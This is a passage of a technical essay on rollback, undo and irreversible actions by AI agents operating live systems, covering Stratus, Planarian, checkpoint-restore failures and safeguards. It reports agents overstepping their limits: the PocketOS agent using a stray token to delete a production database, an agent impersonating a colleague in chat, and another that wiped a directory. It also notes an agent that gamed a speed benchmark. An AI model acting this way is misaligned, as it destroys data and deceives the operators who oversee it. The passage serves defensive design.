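The health check passes. At 2:20 the agent detects that about one payment in ten is failing and rolls the software back. The link changes correctly, and version 1 starts and queries the database for the `address` column. That column no longer exists, so every order now fails instead of one in ten. The server's software is bit-for-bit identical to what it was at 1:59, but version 1 has never run with the new table before.

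The agent has three options, none of which is another software rollback. It can return to version 2 and look for the payment fault while nine in ten customers can still buy. It can write a migration that rejoins the three columns, which will get most addresses right but won't recover details the script dropped when it split them. Or it can restore the database from a backup made before 2 p.m. and lose twenty minutes of orders.

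Teams avoid this problem by changing the table in stages, which freeCodeCamp's *How to manage blue green deployments on AWS ECS with database migrations* calls expand-contract. They first add the new columns while keeping the old one, then deploy version 2, and remove the old column only in a later change.

| Columns in the table | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `address` only | Works | Fails |
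| Old and new columns | Works | Works |
| New columns only | Fails | Works |

In the middle stage, version 2 has to write each address in both the old and new forms. Otherwise, after a rollback, version 1 would start but find no address on the newest orders. AWS notes that the previous version of the application no longer works once the old column is gone. A careful team therefore keeps the column until it is confident that it won't need that version again.

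A pipeline can enforce part of this by rejecting any proposal that both deploys new software and drops a column. The protection comes from planning the data change, which a team that alters its servers in place can also do. Immutable infrastructure makes the planning more important, because a quick rollback is tempting and an agent may be set up to use it without asking.

### Automatic rollback and noticing the fault

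A user in the Agentix discussion asked what would stop an agent from disabling remote access to a server. A normal rollback would be little help, because nobody could connect to run the command. Serokell's *deploy-rs*, a tool for updating NixOS machines from another computer, addresses this problem.

The tool connects over SSH, copies the finished build to the machine and activates it there (Ekala Project). If activation fails, the machine returns to the previous version. If it succeeds, the machine waits 30 seconds by default for the deploying computer to reconnect and confirm. If the agent's new firewall rules block SSH, for example, the confirmation can't arrive, and the machine restores its old rules when the time runs out. This rollback needs no connection because the timer runs on the machine being updated. Both kinds of rollback are on by default.

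The confirmation shows that the machine is reachable and little else. In the shop example, SSH works while one payment in ten fails, so the deploying computer confirms the new version and the timer stops. Any automatic rollback has this limit, because some measurement has to trigger it and it can react only to faults that the measurement detects.

With a health check, Railway sends traffic to a new version only after that version answers a test request with a success code. Until then, the old version keeps serving users (Railway's *Roll back bad deploy*). This is better than a rollback for the faults it catches, because customers never see them. But many programs answer the test request as soon as they start, even if customers can't pay. A test that places an order and pays with a test card would be much more informative but would take more work to maintain.

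Some faults take longer to appear than any check is likely to run. A program may slowly run out of memory, or fail only during a nightly job or after a restart. In *InfraBench*, agents did worse on checks that a repair lasted than on checks that the system worked. Waiting longer before confirming a version would catch more of these faults, but it would also give customers more time to add data that the old version may not be able to read.

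False alarms can also cause harm. If the payment company has an outage ten minutes after a deployment, the new version will appear to have caused the shop's failures, and an automatic rule will roll back a harmless change. If the database has been converted, that rollback could cause an outage in the shop's own system. An agent that misdiagnosed the fault could make the same mistake. A fixed rule can at least check whether the old version still works with the current database before rolling back, and call a person if it doesn't.

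## Undo for agents that repair live systems

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) described an email server whose administrator could roll the whole machine back to before a mistake, repair it, and then replay the mail and deletions that had come in since. The system was built for human operators, who had no safe way to experiment with repairs and who, by estimates Brown and Patterson cited, caused between 20% and 50% of outages.

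NixOS can return to version 41 because Nix stored all of it. An agent that patches one live Kubernetes object after another during an outage leaves no complete versions behind. If its third attempt fails, it can't go back unless something recorded what the first two changed. For such repairs, premise 4 requires an undo that covers a sequence of actions. Few agents have one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

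### How Stratus decides whether to keep a repair

Stratus, one of the agents in the *SREGym* tests, does have such an undo. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) divided the work among four agents, which detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. A fixed program decides which agent runs next, and the undo agent works through a list.

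The repair agent works in batches of commands, called transactions, and Stratus keeps a batch only if the system is no worse afterwards. To make "worse" exact, Chen and colleagues give every state *s* of the system a severity score:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁·|*A*| + *w*₂·|*V*| + *w*₃·|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service agreements (promises about response times, for example), and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system with six alerts, three broken agreements and one unhealthy machine would score 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. A system that is completely down has an infinite score.

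The method assumes that only one agent at a time may change the system, that undoing a batch of commands restores the exact state before it, and that a batch has at most *K* commands, with *K* set to 20.

The figure of 20 came from tests with limits of between 3 and 30 steps. With GPT-4o, Stratus solved none of AIOpsLab's problems in 3 steps and 53.5% in 10, and performance levelled off after about 15. The limit therefore reflects how many steps the agent needs to do its job. It is a poor guide to how much damage the agent can do, because a single `terraform destroy` command can delete all the infrastructure that a Terraform configuration manages.

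Before running a batch of commands, Stratus records the state of the system. It then runs the commands in order and recalculates the score μ. If the system is still running and μ has not risen, Stratus keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Call a state visible if no batch is in progress. Chen and colleagues prove by a short induction that no visible state ever scores higher than *b*, the score when the detection agent found the failure. The first visible state scores exactly *b*. Now suppose that the current one scores at most *b*, and consider what can happen next:

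- An agent reads something, which leaves the state as it was.
- The repair agent finishes a batch and keeps it. The new score is at most the old one, so it is at most *b*.
- The repair agent abandons a batch. Exact undo brings back the old state, which scored at most *b*.

The bound therefore holds no matter how many repairs the agent tries. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stops every copy of a service, patches in a faulty image and starts three copies. The score rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because 30 is more than 15, the undo agent restores the old state, so the visible score is 15 both before and after the attempted repair.

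To undo changes, Stratus keeps a stack, a list whose newest entry is removed first. Each entry holds the earlier state of a Kubernetes object that the agent changed. If the agent patches the same object twice, the undo agent restores the state from before the second patch, then the state from before the first. Restoring them in the opposite order would leave the first patch in place.

The undo agent gives Kubernetes the recorded object as the desired state, and reconciliation brings the cluster back to it, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to reverse each command. Burgess and Couch accepted that this kind of return to a saved state is possible. The agent can also undo more than `kubectl rollout undo` can, because the stack can hold a service's port number as well as a container template.

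Stratus tries to refuse commands that can't be undone. For example, it won't delete a namespace, because that would also delete everything inside it. It makes other commands reversible, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks loops, pipes and chains of shell commands, because a program can check a single `kubectl` command fairly easily but can't check every shell expression that a model might write.

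### The tests with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of Stratus on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, all with GPT-4o.

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retries, but no undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

The full version could retry up to nine times. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems, and five times or more on over 30%. Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last one had left. Chen and colleagues think the failed repairs made the system steadily harder to fix, which would explain why retries alone helped so little.

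The difference between the last two rows is large but comes from only six problems, and the model is old. The results were also sensitive to the model's temperature, a setting for how random its output is. When the researchers raised it, the full version solved between 33.3% and 56.4% of the problems.

AIOpsLab's own agent, using the same model but without Stratus's undo, solved six of the 13 problems (46.2%), twice as many as Stratus did after the researchers removed its undo. Some of the gap in the table may therefore reflect how much the rest of Stratus's design relies on undo, rather than how much undo would help agents in general.

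Stratus fixed all three wrong-port faults, in two to three and a half minutes each. Three of the four problems it failed involved missing users or revoked permissions in a MongoDB database. A stack of Kubernetes objects doesn't contain a database's own list of users, so it is much less help to an agent that experiments with those permissions.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, Stratus solved nine of 18 problems both with and without undo, and two when limited to a single attempt. In eight of the problems, the agent found that restarting the failed containers was enough, because the program that injected the faults didn't recognise the replacements. Chen and colleagues warn that in real systems, restarting may not fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting or defective hardware. They expect undo to help more when repairs are more destructive, and argue that without it, unnoticed side effects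 could build up. ITBench mainly checks whether alerts have stopped, so it wouldn't detect most of those side effects.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The induction is sound, but it bounds only a score made of alerts, broken agreements and unhealthy machines. The score doesn't include lost or leaked data. Suppose a full disk has set off three alerts, and the agent uses a permitted action to free space by deleting old orders. The alerts stop, the score falls, and Stratus keeps the repair. Opening a database to the whole internet could also lower the score if the original fault was a firewall rule that blocked the shop's own servers.

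*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false acceptance" for a check that passes something its users would reject. In the paper's example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores values, and it made the program six times faster by no longer storing them. The program still passed every correctness test because the benchmark's values were predictable and could be regenerated on request. Retries add to this risk, because an agent that keeps trying until a score improves will sometimes end up with a change that improves only the score.

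The second gap is that the proof leaves out intermediate states, which are hidden from Stratus's other agents but not from users. While the score went from 15 to 24 to 30 in the faulty-image example, the service had either no running copies or broken ones. *K* limits the number of commands, not how long they take, and a repair with nine retries could take a service down nine times. Undo won't recover the sales lost in the meantime. If nine in ten customers can still pay, a shop may prefer waiting for an engineer to letting an agent experiment for a quarter of an hour. Stratus could abandon a batch once the score passed a ceiling, but that would also rule out many good repairs, since even an ordinary restart briefly makes things worse.

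Like other automatic rollback, Stratus's check also misses harm that appears later, and unrelated events can distort its result. If traffic drops at midnight, for example, a bad repair may look like an improvement. The proof doesn't account for such events. It assumes that the system doesn't change while agents read logs, but many outages get worse by themselves during that time. At best, the guarantee limits the harm the agent adds to an outage.

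The rule also keeps changes that leave the score the same. In one *SREGym* problem, a component had lost a setting it needed, but Stratus misdiagnosed the problem as a low memory limit in a different component. Raising that limit wouldn't fix anything and probably wouldn't change the score, so the rule as written would keep the change. In the AIOpsLab tests, however, Stratus went back to the original state before trying again.

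Exact undo is the hardest of the three assumptions to meet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't practical for every change, particularly inside applications or when a repair affects outside services. Even if the undo agent restores every Kubernetes object, the system may not recover. Clark and colleagues stage a failure in which a hotel-booking application abandons any connection that takes longer than 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests a second, a brief shortage of processor time makes requests fail, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. An agent could cause such a shortage by restarting many containers at once. Undo would restore the objects, but the retries would continue to overload the system.

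The assumption of a single writer may also fail, because Stratus's lock applies only to its own agents. Engineers can still change the cluster, and so can an autoscaler or a program that keeps the cluster in line with a repository. Restoring a recorded state would discard any correction they had made since, such as the colleague's change to the worker processes. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports tests of this problem in the software that surrounds an agent. The researchers made one change, then a second, legitimate one, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a complete snapshot always failed because it removed both changes.

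### Declarative design and the added undo

All three versions of Stratus in the AIOpsLab test ran on Kubernetes, so they all had declarative objects, images and reconciliation. The version with retries but no undo solved three of the 13 problems. Solving six more depended on a record of earlier states and a rule for when to restore them, both of which Chen and colleagues had added. A team that moves to Kubernetes doesn't get these automatically.

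The declarative design made the undo much easier to build. Kubernetes can supply a description of each object, so Stratus saves that description and writes it back to restore the object. On the nginx server whose settings file an agent edited with `sed`, an undo program would have to copy the file beforehand, make nginx reread it after restoring it, and do something similar for every other program on the machine. Nobody has tested Stratus on servers like that, so it is hard to say how much worse it would do.

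The ITBench repairs depended more on immutable infrastructure itself. When the agent deleted a broken container, Kubernetes started a fresh one without the fault inside the old one. Stratus did not need to record the earlier state because the image and the template already specified it. This works when the fault is inside a container and the declared configuration is correct. It fails in the wrong-port example because the fault is in the declared configuration.

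Strict GitOps would provide the record through the files' version history, so an agent could return to the starting point by restoring an earlier version, without a separate stack. But each attempt would have to go through the pipeline, so nine retries would take far longer. The team would also have to decide whether someone reviews all ten attempts during an outage or only the one that works.

### Stratus compared with general coding agents

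*SREGym* allows a more recent comparison because it tests Stratus and Claude Code with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent attempted each of the 90 problems three times in a quiet system and three times with noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a container that crashes and recovers.

| Agent and model | Repairs that worked, quiet system | Repairs that worked, with noise |
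|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues attribute the top score to Stratus's undo and retries, but the evidence is weak. With 270 runs per agent, Stratus's 2.9-point lead over Claude Code could easily be chance. The two agents also have different tools and instructions, and Stratus condenses logs and measurements before the model reads them. The comparison didn't include a version of Stratus without undo, which would be needed to isolate the effect of undo. The bottom row does show that undo can't make up for a weaker model.

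Claude Code performed nearly as well as Stratus without Stratus's stack, possibly because a stronger model can recover from a failed attempt on its own, for example by recording a setting before changing it. This would fit the ITBench results, where Stratus often corrected its own mistakes, such as an invented image name, on the next attempt without undo. If so, the large effect in the 2025 test may partly reflect how poorly GPT-4o recovered from its errors.

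Noise lowered Stratus's score by 17 points but did not lower Claude Code's. Clark and colleagues found that Stratus often ran out of time in the noisy runs, which had a 30-minute limit. After a wrong diagnosis, it made an average of 1.61 attempts in these runs, compared with 3.82 in a quiet system, so it had fewer chances to benefit from undo. Noise could also distort a check that compares the system's health before and after a repair, but the results don't separate this effect from the lack of time.

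Stratus did best on familiar kinds of fault. In a quiet system, it repaired 83.3% of the 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and Claude Code repaired 71.6%. On 13 problems of new kinds, including disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, Stratus repaired 59.0% and Claude Code 74.4%. Production systems are also far larger than these test systems, the largest of which has 40 services.

These percentages are an even weaker measure of safety, since *SREGym* counts a repair as successful if the system is healthy at the end. An agent that took the service down three times before fixing it scores the same as one that fixed it on the first try. The percentages also don't show whether an agent that failed restored the system to its original state or left it badly damaged. Chen and colleagues counted successes the same way in their own tests, so the claim that Stratus never leaves a system worse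 than it found it still rests mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

### Undo for files and remote services together

Stratus's stack covers Kubernetes objects, but agents also edit files, start programs and change databases, often in a single task. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about the corrections. If someone restores only the files, the report no longer matches the database.

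Their system, Planarian, saves both sides together in a "statepoint". The agent's commands run inside a container. To save a statepoint, Planarian waits for any running command to finish, freezes the container, and records its files and the memory of its programs. After the first statepoint, it usually copies only the memory that has changed. The file system writes changed data to a new place instead of overwriting the old data, so Planarian can take a snapshot of the files without copying them.

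Planarian can't freeze a remote service. It passes the agent's requests through a proxy, a program in between, which prepares a compensating action for each one, meaning a new action that offsets the first. Suppose an agent wants to cancel a few test orders but leaves out the condition that selects them, and so cancels every order in the shop. Planarian would turn the command into something like this (with invented table names):

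```
BEGIN;
CREATE TABLE before_17 AS SELECT * FROM orders;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled';
CREATE TABLE changed_17 AS SELECT id FROM orders;
COMMIT;
```

The three statements between `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` take effect together or not at all. The proxy can copy the old statuses back from the first new table. If a command had added rows, the second table would list which ones to delete. To roll back, Planarian applies the compensating actions from newest to oldest and restores the container's files and programs.

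The agent remembers the failed attempt after the restore. Planarian gives it a description of the restored state and of what happened from that point last time, because an agent that remembered only its own commands might look for files that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a similar system that restores the agent's context as well as its environment but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts.

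Planarian can also fork a statepoint, which gives the agent a second container to try a different repair in. The copy can use a database that makes isolated branches of its own data, but not a remote service that supports only compensating actions, because one attempt would interfere with the other. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict between fidelity and isolation, although an agent may not learn much from the trial without such a database.

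Guo and colleagues report a score up to 15 times higher, but that result came from an agent playing a Mario platform game. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the scores were 1.4 times higher. Some of the gain may come from pauses in the game, since a version that took snapshots but couldn't roll back also beat the agent without snapshots.

The tests closer to operations work measured only how much time undo adds. On nine system-administration tasks, saving a statepoint after every command and rolling back at the end added 1% to the total time. It added under 3% on 16 build and configuration tasks, and 3% on 50 database tasks, where both the container and the database were rolled back. Full snapshots added 20% and 59% on the first two sets. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so they couldn't test whether agents make better repairs when they have undo. The added time was small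 partly because Planarian saves its snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next reply, and a faster model would leave less time for this.

None of this requires declarative files. The agent can change its container with any command, and Planarian can still restore an earlier state. A team could therefore get much of the benefit described in premise 4 without adopting immutable infrastructure, at least for a machine that runs inside such a container. Most production systems don't run in one, and Guo and colleagues designed Planarian for agents on a user's own machine.

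They also assume that nobody else changes the remote data the agent uses, but a shop's customers change it all day. If one of them corrects a delivery address after the mistaken cancellation, restoring the saved rows would probably bring back the old address. Brown and Patterson avoided this kind of loss by replaying users' actions after the repair. Their email server had to record what each user meant to do, such as deleting a particular message, and handle cases where the repair changed something a user had already seen. This is easier for email than it would be for a shop, because email has a small set of standard operations.

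Planarian's prototype can compensate only for SQL database commands, and it rejects remote requests that it can't compensate for. It would treat a Kubernetes cluster as another remote service with its own compensating actions, and Stratus's stack is a reasonable model for those. Neither a stack nor a saved table could undo sending an email.

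## Data and outside effects that rollback cannot restore

Premise 5 is that operators can restore anything the agent can destroy. Whether this is true depends on the action and on what preparations someone made before the agent took it.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Agent researchers have borrowed a classification from database research, where a 1987 design called the saga paired each step of a long job with a second step to offset it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls an action reversible if another action undoes it exactly. An action is compensable if nothing undoes it exactly but a further action leaves things acceptable, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. It is irreversible if no such action exists or the cost is prohibitive, as when an agent deletes the only copy of something.

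Zhai and his co-authors prove that no planner or model, however good, can avoid these effects once the agent has acted. A better model can still avoid taking the action. The proof is one line for each class because the result follows directly from the definitions.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact reversal: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed state. The same command can therefore fall into different reversibility classes on different days, depending on whether a recent copy of the earlier state exists.

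One paper rates 536 tools that agents can use to reach files, databases and online services. Of the 203 that change anything, it rates 115 as irreversible. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance. When one author reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the drafts and 67 were more severe. Much of the disagreement was over the borders between ratings, which are hard to place.

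Suppose a storage service keeps deleted files for 48 hours. An agent's deletion is then reversible only if someone notices it within that time. Programs that need the file fail in the meantime, and recovering the file doesn't undo those failures.

A refund compensates for a payment without undoing all its effects. The customer gets the same amount back, but the payment company may keep its fee, and the customer may have had another payment refused while their account was briefly empty. If the agent paid the wrong supplier, even compensation depends on the supplier returning the money. Zhai and colleagues classify a ticket cancelled for a fee as compensable and a settled financial transaction as irreversible.

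The hardest case is a leaked password. If an agent prints the database password in a public log and an engineer replaces it ten minutes later, anyone who used the old password in that time may have copied the customer table, and changing the password won't get the copy back. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, has a separate class for effects where the software can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the result. If the access log shows that nobody connected, the leak probably did no harm. An agent can't know beforehand whether anyone will use the password, so it should treat printing it as irreversible.

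### Where the lasting data goes

Operators can replace a container freely only if it holds no data they need to keep, so teams store orders, uploaded files and other persistent data in databases and storage volumes, which are disks that outlast the containers attached to them. Immutable infrastructure therefore concentrates persistent data in a few places rather than eliminating it.

A team that keeps all its data in one volume knows what to back up and can protect that volume more strictly than the rest of the system. On a server that people have maintained by hand for years, uploads may be in one folder and a half-forgotten database in another, and nobody can be sure the backup includes both.

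The drawback is that a single deletion can now destroy all the data, and it closely resembles a deletion that is harmless elsewhere. Deleting a broken container and letting Kubernetes start a new one was enough to solve many of the ITBench problems Stratus was tested on. An agent that tries the same repair on a volume destroys the data stored there.

### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Most of the details come from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and nobody else has confirmed what the agent was doing beforehand or how badly customers suffered. The hosting company, Railway, published its own statement about the deletion.

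By Crane's account, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. This required a Railway token, a password used by programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes.

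The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway's system required no confirmation, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's account of its earlier behaviour may be only a plausible story. The agent also quoted an instruction never to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked, and Crane says the project had its own safety rules. All of these were text for the model to read, and nothing enforced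 them.

The deletion happened on a Friday. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The restored database was missing some newer customers, whom the payment company was still charging. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

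The data was recovered, as Crane announced on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. It also says the customer has all its data back.

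Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab says that some tokens were restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. Crane's complaint still has some force, because none of these restrictions limits a token to a task such as managing domains. A token restricted to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

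They also disagree about the backups. Crane says they were lost with the volume, as Railway had warned in its documentation. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site for every customer. The statement doesn't identify which copy Railway restored. PocketOS couldn't use a backup that only Railway could reach, so the distinction hardly mattered to it that Saturday.

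Railway's dashboard already had a safeguard that would have worked. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, only an administrator could delete a volume there, and had to pass a two-factor check if the account used one. A program then scheduled the deletion, emailed the administrators, and waited 48 hours for someone to cancel before destroying the disk's contents. The agent used the API, which deleted volumes at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups.

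| Safeguard | Likely effect in the PocketOS case |
|---|---|
| Rolling back the software | None, because the software was undamaged |
| Reviewing changes before they take effect | None, because the agent went around Railway's review screen |
| A token that works only in staging | Railway would have refused to delete the production volume |
| A 48-hour delay on API deletions | Crane could have cancelled the deletion that afternoon |
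| A daily backup under separate credentials | PocketOS would have lost at most a day of data |

The safeguards in the last three rows would have prevented most or all of the harm, and a team can adopt all of them while still repairing its servers by hand. Strict GitOps, which withholds live credentials from the agent, comes closest to helping, but it fails if the agent can read a file containing a forgotten token. The agent can then destroy anything the token gives it permission to destroy, and Crane didn't know that this token had such broad permissions.

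Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. This is partly fair, although PocketOS had assigned the agent a task in staging. Premise 5 failed here because nobody had made sure that PocketOS could restore the data itself. Its provider rescued it, as DataTalks.Club's provider had done two months earlier, but neither could have counted on that help.

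### Restored agents that repeat their actions

Agents crash too, and the software that runs them often saves checkpoints of the conversation and the task's progress. After a crash, the agent resumes from the latest checkpoint, but any changes it made to outside systems after that checkpoint remain. For example, if the agent had created a server, the server still exists, but the agent has no record of creating it and may well create another.

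Ordinary programs prevent duplicate actions with a request identifier. The program saves the identifier before sending the request and reuses it when retrying, so the service can recognise and ignore the duplicate. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that this fails when a language model writes the request. After a restore, the model writes the request again with a new identifier, so the service treats it as new. Using the model's least random setting doesn't reliably help, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

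In a small test using Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and simulated services, all ten runs that went back to a checkpoint repeated an action that had already taken effect, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Claude Code and Cursor. For all of them, they found user reports of repeated or leftover effects, such as emails sent twice and customers charged twice. These reports can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that it isn't limited to one product. None of the frameworks guarantees that an action happens exactly once, and Google warns in its framework's documentation that rewinding an agent can't undo its effects on other systems.

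A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. For example, an agent might get approval for one deletion, carry it out, and then return to a checkpoint where the approval looks unused. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals refused it. KedgeFlow's gateway keeps such a record outside the agent, so a restored agent couldn't use the same approval twice through that gateway.

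*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at a broader range of failures. The researchers ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks in each of five frameworks, for 1,735 runs in total. In each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and checked for five kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong after the restore | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent's notes say a deployment file passed its checks, but the file has gone back to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
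| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The conversation says the tests passed, but the files date from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The agent emails a confidential file to someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent or a tool gives a different result the second time | A random selection of tests misses the fault that an earlier selection found | 67.7% |
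| The agent has no record of something it did outside | It creates a second cloud password, while the first stays active and nobody keeps track of it | 2.3% |

The percentages count failures that could have changed the result of the task, a much weaker standard than actual harm. Among the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI save mainly the agent's progress, Hermes and Cline save its files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine. E2B had none of the failures in the table's top two rows because its files and running programs always came from the same moment. But a snapshot of the agent's machine cannot include the outside world, so the other failures remain possible.

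The 2.3% in the bottom row is misleadingly low for operations agents because most of the benchmark tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, so few had outside effects for the agent to lose track of. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Real crashes seldom come at exactly the worst moment, so these aren't rates to expect in practice, but they show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

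A better solution is to keep the record where a restore can't erase it. A conventional program could create the request identifier, store it outside the checkpoint and attach it to every retry. Zheng and his co-authors propose a program that logs each irreversible action and has a second model compare any request made after a restore with the log. If the request means the same as a logged one, the agent gets the old reply and the action isn't repeated. They haven't built the program yet, and the second model could misjudge a request.

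Declarative configuration helps here. An agent can declare twice that a service should have three copies and still get three, whereas running a command to add one copy twice adds two. Terraform offers similar protection as long as the state file survives. But configuration files don't declare which messages or payments should exist, so those still need the identifier or the log.

A restore may also bring back the mistake that made it necessary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess 95 failed runs. By that assessment, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. Hardly any of the runs touched a shared system.

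The paper's best example of an outside effect comes from a separate run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Rolling back the agent would have ended the wait, but its chat account would have kept the wrong name.

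### Protecting what rollback cannot restore

Delayed deletion is probably the cheapest remedy, since it adds only two days of storage costs. It protects against the deletion of a volume but not of data inside one, so if an agent runs `DELETE FROM orders`, the 48-hour delay never starts. The delay may also end before anyone notices a mistake made before a long weekend. The workflow Railway published before the incident could accept a signal to override the delay as well as one to cancel the deletion, so an agent shouldn't hold credentials that can send the override.

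Deletion protection, which Grigorev turned on after losing his database, has the same gap, because an agent can still empty every table in a protected database. An agent with the necessary access could also treat a blocked deletion as an error to fix and turn the protection off.

Backups cover both kinds of loss if the agent can't reach them. The simplest arrangement is to keep them in a separate account whose password isn't on any machine the agent can read. The system being backed up may add new copies there but can't delete old ones. With nightly backups, the shop may still lose a day of orders. More frequent backups reduce that loss but cost more.

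Like any restored snapshot, a restored backup discards whatever people have done since. PocketOS presumably faced this when Railway recovered the old database after customers had spent a weekend working in another copy. A more careful undo, of a kind that Waghmare and Sufi tested, first checks that the agent's change is still there:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'paid'
WHERE id = 17 AND status = 'cancelled';
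```

If a colleague has since marked order 17 as refunded, this command changes nothing, and a person can decide what to do. In the tests, commands like this did not overwrite later changes. But the check doesn't show who cancelled the order. If the customer also asked to cancel it after the agent's mistake, the command would reinstate an order the customer no longer wants.

Teams also need to practise restoring. Grigorev's nightly job, which loads a copy of the database and queries it, is a good model because it checks the data as well as whether a backup file exists. It also shows how long a restore takes. If a backup takes twelve hours to load, the outage will last at least that long. Agents shouldn't improvise restores. In the case of the deleted home directory, Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wiped everything while trying to undo its own error.

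The expand-contract method of changing a database's structure keeps the old software working and also leaves the only irreversible step, removing the old column, until last. The earlier steps, adding columns and copying data into them, destroy nothing, so an agent can do them with little supervision. The removal can wait for a fresh backup and a person's approval, and by then the agent has found out whether the rest of its plan works. Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps in general.

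Finally, a team can leave irreversible actions to people. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting agents read freely, make fully reversible changes and then notify someone, and ask before making a compensable change unless it fits an agreed budget. They would require a person's approval every time for anything harder to undo, including irreversible actions.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes similar rules for an agent that responds to network intruders. The agent may quarantine a mailbox without human approval once a second model has checked the reasoning, but a person must approve disconnecting a machine. The paper classes disconnection as irreversible even though the machine can be reconnected, which makes sense if the work lost in the meantime counts. The agent must also write a rollback script for every action it proposes. The tests measured how well and how fast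 the system detected intruders, so they provide no evidence that the scripts work.

Such rules can tire reviewers with requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on simulated tasks such as banking. The rules would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, but would also have interrupted 651 of the 770 successful ordinary runs. A simpler rule that stopped only high-severity actions would have interrupted 458 of those runs but caught only nine of the attacks.

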